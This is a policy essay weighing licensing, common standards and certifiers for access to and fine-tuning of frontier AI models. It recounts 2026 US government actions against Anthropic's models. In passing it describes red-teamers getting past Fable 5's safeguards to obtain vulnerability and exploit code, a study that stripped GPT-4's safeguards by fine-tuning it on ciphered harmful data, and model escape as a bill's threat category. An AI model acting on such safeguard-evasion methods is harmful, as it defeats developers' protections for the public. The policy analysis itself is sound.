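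Inspectors may enter without notice and copy records. They check stocks against the inventory and entry logs against the list of cleared staff. A laboratory must report a theft, loss or release immediately.

The authorities can suspend or revoke a registration, and the laboratory must then stop work and secure or give up its stocks. In July 2019 the CDC used this power even against the US Army, halting this work at its infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, partly because of problems decontaminating waste water. The institute did not return to full operation until spring 2020. Laboratories that lose their registration can appeal.

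A licence to fine-tune could copy the registration, the personal clearance and the right of appeal fairly directly. It could also copy the narrow scope. A bank licensed to tune a cyber model on its own software would need an amendment before tuning it on anyone else's.

Unlike a pathogen, which sits in the customer's freezer, a closed model stays on the developer's servers, along with the tuning data and the records of use. An inspector would therefore learn more at the developer's offices than at the customer's. A closed model is also easier to control in this respect, because a regulator that revoked a licence would have nothing to retrieve from the customer.

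Other differences make AI harder to license. A list of restricted models would need constant revision as new models came out and older ones stopped being exceptional, whereas the list of pathogens changes slowly. A background check is also less informative about a company with a tuned model than about a microbiologist with anthrax, because much of the danger from a tuned model depends on its training data. The office would have to review the data as well as the people, and might have to repeat the review for each new tuning job.

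Anthrax also occurs naturally in soil, where the programme does not apply. Controlling laboratory stocks is still worthwhile because finding, growing and handling a dangerous strain takes skill. By contrast, once someone publishes a model's weights, anyone can download a perfect copy.

Finally, a licence would not give the customer a right to buy. Just as a registered laboratory still has to find someone willing to send it a sample, a licensed bank would still have to find a developer willing to sell. A licence introduced today would permit holders to buy fine-tuning, but no developer publicly offers it for its strongest model. The licence would help refused applicants only if the law also required developers to serve licence holders, or at least to give reasons for turning them away.

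### What the American proposals of 2026 would license

An American licence would probably need a new law. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examined government approval for training a model, publishing its weights or offering access to it. They concluded that the courts would probably allow such a scheme but that agencies could not create it without Congress. They thought free speech law probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They also advised regulators to define clearly what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins, because people can demand a fair procedure when the government takes an entitlement away. A law on customer licences would have to define the same things for customers.

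Several proposals were before Congress or in circulation by late 2026, and they would license quite different things.

| Proposal | What the government could permit or stop | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Charter framework | A company's right to operate, and the release of each high-risk system | Congress for companies worth $1 billion or more, a new federal authority for smaller ones |
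| Senate negotiators' draft | The release of certain advanced models | The government, subject to challenge in federal court |
| FRONTIER Act | The right of outside verifiers to assess developers and, in an emergency, a developer's work on a model | The Commerce Department |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The release or use of a model that poses an extreme near-term risk | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

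Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter framework is the most sweeping proposal. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes charters, modelled on the oversight of national banks, that companies would have to renew every ten years. High-risk systems would have to demonstrate their safety in isolated government facilities. Jayapal released the framework in October but had not introduced it as a bill by late November. It doesn't define an "AI company", so a firm that fine-tunes someone else's model and sells the result might need its own charter. If so, the framework would license some firms that fine-tune models without judging any particular piece of fine-tuning.

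The Senate draft would let the government veto the release of models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill to make developers design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The senators had published no text by mid-September and were still discussing how much power the government would have.

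The licence in the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, is for auditors. Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026) describes a system in which the largest developers would hire independent verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The department would also set "modification criteria", which might affect when a changed model counts as a new one. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the commerce secretary could order a developer to suspend or restrict its work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Such an order could presumably stop fine-tuning.

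The bill may change before it goes any further. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking it and might proceed without her Republican co-author. The reported changes concern state laws, incident reports, and AI systems that help build other AI systems, but not customers.

Anthropic's draft would set the highest bar for stopping a model. It would cover a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The government could block a model only if it foreseeably threatened, in the near term, to cause over $1 billion in damage or to kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The threat must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's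 escape from its developer's control. Anthropic has an obvious interest in how it is regulated, but requiring a judge's approval would also limit political misuse of the power.

None of these proposals, as their sponsors and lawyers have described them, would specify who may fine-tune a model. The closest is Senator Mark Warner's proposed SAFE AI Act, which Crowell & Moring also describe. It would prohibit software meant to bypass AI safety controls. Depending on the wording, that could cover a model fine-tuned to stop refusing dangerous requests. The Act would ban only that kind of result, and everyone else could still fine-tune without government permission.

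Congress could still regulate customers indirectly. If it gave an agency power to block a model's release, the agency could allow the release on condition that the developer offered fine-tuning only to approved organisations. A customer refused under those terms might have no right to challenge them. A law that openly licensed customers could at least state the criteria and provide an appeal.

### Open-weight models and the capability gap

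The most serious objection to a customer licence is that a refused applicant can download an open-weight model and fine-tune that instead. Williams and colleagues accept that many of the duties they would place on developers are impractical for open models, because a developer can't monitor or cut off people who run the model on their own machines.

Supporters can reply that a licence protects the capability gap between the best restricted models and the best open ones. Narayanan and Kapoor put that gap at a few months at most. If a restricted model can find serious flaws in widely used software in January, and open models can do the same in May, careful licensing gives defenders four months to find and repair those flaws.

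The value of those months depends on the danger. Software companies can issue a repair within days, although hospitals and water companies may take much longer to install it. A few months would help far less against a new biological weapon, since vaccines and better screening of DNA orders take time to put in place. The reply also assumes that defenders have access to the restricted model. If the licensing office were slow to approve them, they would lose the time the licence was meant to give them.

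Some open-weight models may currently be just as capable as the closed models that customers can fine-tune, so an applicant who was refused a licence to tune a closed model might lose nothing by switching to an open one. The reply that open models are less capable works better for permission to use restricted cyber models. It would also apply to fine-tuning if developers began to let customers tune their strongest models.

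Refusing a licence can also make an applicant harder to monitor. A company that tunes a hosted model leaves its data and requests on the developer's servers, where someone may notice a problem. If refused, it could tune an open model on its own hardware, where the developer would have no such records. For applicants who seem only slightly risky, a licence with close monitoring may be safer than a refusal. Refusal makes more sense for the few who could do great harm with the stronger hosted model before anyone noticed.

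To preserve the gap for longer, a government would have to stop developers from publishing the weights of very capable models. Some supporters of licensing want this. Anderljung and colleagues quote Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, who called for a system in which companies could not freely share tools above a certain size and capability around the world. Such a system would be a release licence, and the customer licence would depend on it. A release licence would also be a step towards the widening restrictions that Kapoor and Narayanan warned about.

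Even then, a national law would bind only developers in its jurisdiction. If a company in another country published an equally capable model, American customers could download it, and the government would have to ban possession of the file or accept that anyone could get a model as capable as the licensed one. A customer licence would therefore need an end date for each model, or at least a regular review, so that people did not keep applying for permission to fine-tune one model when they could freely download another just as capable.

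## The case for a common standard or an independent certifier

The body that carries out those reviews need not be a government office. Developers could agree on one set of vetting rules, or hand the vetting to an outside organisation that works from a published standard. Supporters want every applicant to face the same test, as they would under a licensing system, without giving officials the power to pick individual customers. They also hope specialists can revise a standard faster than a legislature can amend a law, although European AI standards have run late.

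### Three ways to organise it

| | Who writes the rules | Who decides a case | Who pays | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared rules among developers | The developers together | Each developer | Each developer | Each developer, and perhaps an association that can expel members |
| Independent certification | A standards body outside the developers | A certifier | Usually the applicant | Developers, by turning away uncertified applicants |
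| Public standard, private certifiers | A public authority | A private certifier | The applicant or the developer | The authority, which can penalise developers and disqualify certifiers |

Under shared rules, a hospital would still apply to a developer for permission to fine-tune a model, but Google and OpenAI would ask for the same documents and apply the same tests. This would be cheap and could start without a new law. But agreements among rivals to refuse the same customers can violate American competition law, so agreeing on criteria would be legally safer for developers than keeping a joint blacklist. Each developer would still make its own mistakes, and an applicant refused by one could still apply to another.

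With independent certification, the hospital would go through one examination and show the certificate to any developer. Card payments work roughly like this. In 2006, Visa, Mastercard and three other card companies set up a council that publishes security rules for anyone who handles card data. Large merchants usually hire a council-approved assessor, and the card companies enforce the rules through contracts.

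Under Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme, the government's cyber security agency sets five basic technical controls, such as firewalls and prompt software updates, and private firms certify organisations against them for a fee. Applicants who pay for and choose their own certifier have a reason to look for a lenient one. An authority could prevent this by assigning certifiers to applicants, or by checking a sample of each certifier's decisions.

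### Customer screening by DNA synthesis companies

Companies that make DNA to order adopted common customer checks before any government required them. Customers send in a genetic sequence, and the company posts them the DNA. In 2006 the *Guardian* showed the danger by having a short piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a London address.

Five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and published a common protocol that November. Members compare each order with a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins. They also verify the customer's identity and check the name against sanctions lists. If a sequence comes from a controlled pathogen, they look into the customer's institution and the reason for the order. They keep their records for at least eight years.

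The US health department published draft guidance in the same month and a final version in 2010. The guidance asked all suppliers to run much the same checks, but compliance was voluntary. In 2024 the White House science office issued a framework under which researchers with federal funding would have to buy from suppliers that screened their orders and customers. This would make the industry's practice a condition of purchase for many customers, but not a legal duty for suppliers. In May 2025 an executive order told the office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and the office missed that deadline.

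The consortium estimates that its members hold about 80% of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity. Some companies outside it screen voluntarily and others don't. Screening costs money because a scientist has to investigate each false alarm, so a company that skips it can charge less and deliver sooner.

Membership does not guarantee careful screening either. With the FBI's approval, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers. They reported in 2024 that 36 suppliers, including consortium members, had shipped the fragments.

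Fine-tuning has fewer sellers than DNA synthesis, so an agreement among a handful of developers and cloud companies could cover nearly all the strongest closed models. But orders would be harder to screen, because nobody has a list of dangerous training examples comparable to the lists of dangerous sequences that DNA companies use. In 2024, Danny Halawi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on harmful material written in a cipher, so that each training example looked harmless. A fine-tuning standard would therefore have to rely more on knowing the customer and testing the tuned model.

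### What AI developers have agreed so far

The leading developers, their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, and the US standards agency do not appear to have published in 2025 or 2026 any shared standard on who may fine-tune a model. The Forum could write one. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year.

In March 2025 members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, this includes attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. That presumably covers new ways to remove safeguards through fine-tuning, so one member could warn the others about them, but such warnings would not give members a common test for customers.

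The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (February 2026) describes joint documents on handling dual-use prompts in cybersecurity and biology. These documents concern how a model should respond, regardless of who is asking. The forum also planned to try sharing information with AI companies outside its membership, which a vetting standard would also require. The forum's *Publications* lists papers up to July 2026 on safety tests, security practices and outside assessments, but none has customer vetting or fine-tuning in its title.

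The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, has drafted voluntary guidance for developers on managing misuse, but it includes no common test for vetting their customers. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, mentions limiting access to vetted users as one possible safeguard and leaves developers to work out how to vet them.

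The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that NIST fill part of this gap. Under an executive order of June 2026, the US government helps to choose "trusted partners" who get early access to frontier models, but it has published no selection criteria. The federation wants NIST to consult the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, then publish criteria based on what an organisation does. Federally funded research centres would assess the models, and would have no stake in the result because they don't depend on developers' money. The proposal concerns permission to use models rather than to fine-tune them, but its criteria would be a natural starting point for a fine-tuning standard.

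Outside checks on developers are also at an early stage. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the standards for these checks as "nascent" and notes that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses their private information. A certifier of customers would depend less on developers, since it would mostly need the applicant's records. But it would still need developers' records to check whether they were turning away uncertified applicants.

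### The Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model

The most direct proposal for independent control of access is the Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model, which Toh and Jain published in September 2026. It sorts AI systems into three tiers and sets access conditions for each.

Tier 1, AI for Learning, is for students, teachers and the general public. Its systems are deliberately limited in capability, and people may use them anonymously and download their weights. Tier 2, AI for Exploration, gives researchers and businesses more capable systems that are still below the frontier. The controls tighten as capability rises, so a developer might publish the weights of the least capable systems under a licence that restricts their use, but require customers of the most capable ones to register, prove their identity and accept monitoring.

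In Toh and Jain's system, Tier 3, Full-Scale Frontier AI, is open only to vetted organisations for vetted purposes. The weights stay private, and the provider logs all use and can revoke access. Permission to fine-tune depends on the tier, but they don't set separate criteria for fine-tuning.

Four axes determine the tier. The capability axis uses training compute, benchmark scores and tests for dangerous abilities, and these tests should count most at the border between Tiers 2 and 3. The autonomy axis runs from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources or change how it is deployed. The two highest levels push a system towards Tier 3. The domain axis raises the tier of systems for fields such as biological design, defence or critical infrastructure.

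The fourth axis combines the system's declared purpose with evidence of its safety. The purpose sets a minimum tier, and the evidence affects how strict the conditions are within that tier. A system without this evidence may have to move up a tier until the developer supplies it.

The highest result decides:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

Each term is the tier, from 1 to 3, that one of four axes indicates: capability (C), autonomy (A), domain (D), and usage and safety (S). A declared purpose can raise the tier but never lower it, so a developer can't get a frontier model into Tier 1 by calling it a teaching aid.

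The rule also makes mistakes more likely to put a system in too high a tier than too low a one. Suppose a system belongs in Tier 2 on all four axes, but an assessor has a 10% chance of wrongly placing it in Tier 3 on each. If the mistakes are independent, the system has a 34% chance of ending up in Tier 3. That may be acceptable for a cyber model, but it would burden many ordinary businesses.

A second formula limits how widely a provider may offer a system:

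X ≤ B(C, A, D, S)

X is the breadth of access, from 0 for none to 1 for anonymous download, and B is the highest X that a regulating body should allow. B must not rise as capability, autonomy or the stakes of the domain increase, and it must not fall as the evidence of safety improves. Beyond a certain capability, B is zero and nobody should build or deploy the system. The formula limits how B can change but doesn't set its values, so two bodies could follow it and set very different limits.

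Suppose a water company wants to fine-tune a closed model on ten years of maintenance logs. The tuned model would diagnose faults and propose changes to water pressure, which an engineer would have to approve. The original model is well below the frontier, which suggests Tier 2 for capability. The tuned model would carry out several steps with human checkpoints, which is level 2 on the autonomy scale and also suggests Tier 2. But critical infrastructure control is a high-consequence domain, and Toh and Jain place operational use in such domains in Tier 3 at least. The highest rating determines the overall tier, so the model would fall in Tier 3. The company would need vetting, and the provider would have to log everything the company did with the model.

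The company could dispute this by arguing that a model that only proposes pressure changes gives advice and controls nothing. An assessor who agreed could put the request in Tier 2. The autonomy score is also uncertain, because an engineer who approves every proposal without reading it is not a real checkpoint.

The assessor would also have to classify a model that doesn't exist yet. Toh and Jain warn that a safety evaluation of an open-weight model does not apply to modified versions, and the same problem arises when a customer tunes a closed model. The assessor could assign the request a provisional tier before training, then test the tuned model before the company deployed it.

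The tiers classify systems rather than applicants, which is a larger gap for fine-tuning. If a hostile government's front company submitted the same request as the water company, both would fall in Tier 3, and someone would then have to tell the applicants apart. Toh and Jain would consider legitimate need, organisational responsibility, technical safeguards and the consequences of misuse, but they give no test for any of these and no way to weigh them against each other.

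They prefer an independent body to developers and to regulators, whose legal thresholds they call "authoritative but slow and coarse". A national AI safety institute would fill this role in each country. Most such institutes belong to governments, so they would be more independent of developers than of politicians.

Toh and Jain want an international standards body modelled on the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the technical rules of the internet. Companies follow those rules voluntarily because equipment that doesn't follow them can't communicate with other companies' equipment. A developer that ignored an access standard wouldn't have this problem, and might gain the customers its rivals turned away.

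Toh and Jain report no trial of the model on real applications, and they acknowledge that it depends on institutions to run it and on a young science of evaluation. A first trial would require few resources. Several assessors could separately sort the same 50 fine-tuning requests, then compare their results to see how often they agreed.

### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed a way to use private expertise while governments set the goals. Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which such a market would regulate. They think governments struggle to turn laws into technical requirements quickly enough. Industry standards can be more detailed, but they leave choices about values to people whom voters can't remove. Deciding how much risk to accept for better hospital software, for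 example, is a political choice, unlike the mostly technical task of checking that an applicant is a real hospital.

In their scheme, the government decides what results it wants and licenses private regulators that can show they achieve them. AI companies must hire and pay a licensed regulator, but they can choose which one and switch. The regulators write detailed rules, monitor compliance and, where the government allows it, collect fines. They compete on cost and efficiency, while the licence should prevent them from competing by being lax. The government audits the results and can suspend or revoke a licence. It might also limit each regulator's share of the market so that none becomes too large to close down.

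In Hadfield and Clark's example about biological weapons, the government would set a deadline for every frontier developer to hire a licensed red-teaming company, one that attacks a model to find its weaknesses. A group of experts would license companies whose methods gave high confidence that a model wouldn't help terrorists make certain toxins. At first the experts would have to judge what "high confidence" means, but they would add more specific requirements as they learned from the results.

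This example is about testing models, but a government could adapt it to vetting customers by limiting both how many dangerous applicants a certifier approves and how many honest ones it refuses. Hadfield and Clark describe a similar pair of limits in a Chinese technical standard for chatbots, which requires a model to refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

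To measure a certifier's errors, the government could send it invented applicants, much as the MIT researchers tested DNA suppliers. To be 95% confident that the certifier approved fewer than 5% of dangerous applicants, the government would need to send 59 test applications and have none approved, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Inventing 59 convincing companies for each certifier would be a lot of work, and real attackers might be more convincing.

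*Both eyes open* (2023) uses a mathematical model of a market in private AI regulators to examine how the government should reward them. It warns against paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour. Companies would learn to behave well whenever regulators watched closely, so the regulators would earn nothing from their vigilance and would stop investing in it. The paper recommends paying them routinely and withholding the money when they miss something they should have caught. Its model assumes a government strong enough to make every company that deploys advanced AI work with a regulator.

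Private regulators could also work across borders. Hadfield and Clark expect them to hold licences in several countries, and governments could agree to recognise each other's tests. A company with offices in three countries might then need only one certificate to fine-tune a model.

### What California enacted

On 9 September 2026 California enacted two laws that create parts of such a market. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets these organizations charge the companies they assess market rates, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result. The agency must also convene working groups, including safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, to help identify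 standards.

The law states that no one has to hire one of these organisations before developing or deploying AI. A press release from the California State Senate called the framework voluntary and linked it to advice from the governor's expert panel, whose report (by Bommasani and colleagues) had recommended more third-party evaluation. According to an analysis from the California State Assembly, an earlier draft would have had a state agency publish an "advanced safety standard" for systems well above the legal minimum, but the enacted law contains no such standard.

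Under AB 1405, anyone who sells or carries out audits of compliance with state AI law must register with the same agency from 1 January 2029. The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) forbids auditors to assess their own work or to negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. Someone who held a responsible post at a company can't audit the same subject there for a year. Auditors must give their report to the company they audited, but the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

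Neither law provides for certifying customers or determines who may use or fine-tune a model. SB 813 touches on fine-tuning only in its provision on lawsuits over harm from the "development, modification, or use" of an AI system. In such a lawsuit, a court may consider an audit that followed one of the identified standards, but the audit doesn't settle the case. A company that had fine-tuned a model could therefore cite such an audit in its defence, which gives it a modest reason to commission one.

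AB 1405 requires the agency to give an auditor written reasons, and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision, before removing the auditor from the register. Applicants for fine-tuning lack this protection. A customer standard could copy the rule almost word for word.

California has begun to approve checkers, as Hadfield and Clark proposed, but it has not set the outcomes or required developers to hire a checker. It may take those steps later. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit" and that the laws were a first step towards audit requirements.

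### Developers who stay out

If four developers adopt a voluntary standard that requires a certificate and a fifth refuses, applicants who can't get certified will go to the fifth. Cloud companies could create the same problem. Microsoft sets its own rules for fine-tuning OpenAI's models, so both companies would have to adopt the standard.

A government could close the gap by writing the standard into law. California already has a weak form of this. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish their approach to incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If a standards body published rules for fine-tuning, those developers would probably have to explain how they were addressing them, though they could still decline to follow them. The European Union offers an incentive instead. A company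 that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to meet the AI Act requirements that the standard covers.

Writing a standard into law makes it harder to change. If the law names one version, the legislature has to act again whenever the standard improves. If the law refers to the current version, a private body can change people's legal duties without a vote.

Governments could also put pressure on developers that want public contracts by buying AI services only from those that apply the standard to all their customers. Britain has required Cyber Essentials certificates for some central government contracts since 2014, but most British businesses still don't have one, presumably because most never bid for that work. A purchasing rule would probably work better on the few American developers that sell to the government than on a foreign developer that doesn't.

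Insurance is the weakest of these remedies for now. An insurer could charge a developer more for selling fine-tuning to uncertified customers, which might persuade the developer to adopt the standard. The British government says that organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls make 92% fewer insurance claims, though some of that difference may arise because careful organisations are more likely to adopt the controls. Insurers also need records of past losses to set a price, and fine-tuned frontier models have produced hardly any. A developer that doubts a court would hold it responsible also has little reason to buy the insurance.

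Only a legal duty would bind a developer that has no government contracts and no insurance, and imposing that duty requires the kind of legislation that a voluntary standard was meant to avoid.

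## What happened when the US government took over access decisions in 2026

In 2026 the Trump administration gained a large say in who could use some American frontier models. It did so without new legislation, through purchasing rules, export controls and requests to developers. These measures covered the use of models rather than fine-tuning, but they show how the US government behaved once it began making access decisions.

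### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the two sides then fell out over the use of Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

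On 3 March 2026, Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The government normally uses this label only for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The label allowed the Pentagon to stop its contractors from using Claude in their work for the military, but other customers could keep using it.

Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation made under a law about adversaries sabotaging national security systems. She found that officials had acted "based on a desire to make a public example" of the company. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) describes her as finding that the government unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy.

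On 25 September a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. This law covers the risk that "any person", hostile or not, might manipulate what the government buys. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the panel asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation as a breach of its terms. The majority accepted that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

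The majority also disagreed with Lin about motive. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority found the designation followed from Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term and had nothing to do with its public advocacy. The Pentagon had skipped steps the law requires before excluding a supplier, but the majority called this a harmless error.

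Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal questions. Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation was still in force in late November.

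### The executive order of 2 June

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose ability to find and exploit software flaws alarmed officials. Anthropic limited access to the partners in Project Glasswing, and White House officials objected to widening it. Anthropic still announced an expansion on 2 June, the day Trump signed an executive order on the same subject, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI.

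Trump had called off an earlier signing on 21 May, telling reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, PBS reported. According to Tom's Hardware, the earlier draft would have given the government 90 days to examine a new model. The signed order gave it up to 30.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), sets out a voluntary procedure. Agencies develop a classified test of a model's cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together.

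The order says that nothing in this part of it authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing models. This provision limits only what officials may set up under that part, and a later clause preserves whatever powers agencies already have under other laws, including export controls. The provision also doesn't mention using or fine-tuning a model, so it would not clearly rule out a licence requirement for customers. A company could not sue the government for violating the provision, because the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

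Some lawyers doubted from the start that the procedure would stay voluntary. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* warned that a developer who declined to take part would risk national security scrutiny and reputational damage. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that three days after the order, a further directive told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology.

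### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5 only to a small group of Glasswing partners. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and Mythos 5 has fewer.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company had to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, wrote that Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known American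 use of export controls of this kind.

The letter did not say what the danger was. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past Fable 5's safeguards and make the model identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws.

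Anthropic then tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, even Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit. Anthropic was judging its own product and wanted it back on sale, but more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. The government did not publicly identify a specific threat.

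A senior White House official, speaking anonymously to Politico, called the export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us." This is compatible with Anthropic's account, since officials may have spent hours urging the company to act on a report it considered trivial. Without a record of those conversations, outsiders can't tell whether the officials' requests were reasonable.

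On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had been working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune.

Lutnick's letter lifting the controls said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models, report malicious activity and provide Mythos 5 only to approved American organisations. Anthropic said it would give government testers more early access to its models and their safeguards, give the government computing power for testing and research, and help write a voluntary standard for the whole industry. It had already trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's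 technique in over 99% of cases, though the filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

### GPT-5.6, Gold Eagle and the unpublished framework

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 returned for some customers, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. It said that the government had asked it to start this way and knew who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, treats this as approval in all but name.

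In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Executive Order 14409 had called for a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws, check findings and help distribute repairs. That part of the order does not address who may use a model. But CNBC reported that the Glasswing and Daybreak partner lists would need government approval, and that Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of those approvals. CNBC relied on two unnamed people, according to The Next Web. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases".

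That denial doesn't settle the matter, because it was about releases and CNBC's claim was about partners. The executive order openly gives the government a role in choosing partners. Formally, a developer can keep a partner the government objects to, but it's unclear whether it could in practice, and a developer that had watched Anthropic lose two models overnight might not want to try.

The framework for these reviews was due by 1 August. The White House said it had met the deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). By September, a coalition of groups from left and right was asking for the framework (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). It was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders could not tell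 which models it covered or whether developers could still share models with foreign governments.

The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) relays leaked details from an Axios report based on three unnamed sources. According to the report, the framework covers closed models and exempts open-source ones. A developer would have to limit its own employees' use of a new model during the 30-day review. If the report is right, the review leaves out the models that anyone can fine-tune without permission.

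### How much of this was political

Politicization means making access decisions to reward, punish or bargain rather than to meet the stated safety criteria. Lin's ruling is the clearest finding of politicization, because she examined the government's reasons and concluded that it was punishing Anthropic for its public statements. But the appeals court panel considered the same facts and found no link between those statements and the government's actions.

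The label was also a purchasing decision by the Pentagon, and customers often drop suppliers whose terms they dislike. It is less common for a customer to brand the supplier a security risk and bar its own contractors from using the product. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, explained the label in November by saying that Anthropic refused to allow uses such as battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That sounds like a contract dispute in which one side had unusual power over the other.

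The Pentagon can answer that a supplier whose model might refuse an order is a real danger in wartime, but its own conduct doesn't fit that argument well. CNBC reported that the military used Claude in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, and Anthropic's engineers have reportedly helped the NSA use Mythos in cyber operations. However, armed forces can't replace software immediately, and one part of the government may trust a supplier that another part has rejected.

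There is less evidence of a political motive for the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Center for American Progress points to the administration's feud with Anthropic and its record of pursuing opponents, but concedes that the action may have been legitimate and another administration might have done the same. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, thought the big question was whether the government was singling Anthropic out. The delay to GPT-5.6 suggests it wasn't, or at least not for long. The Commerce Department also gave Anthropic its models back within three weeks, while the Pentagon was still fighting the company in court.

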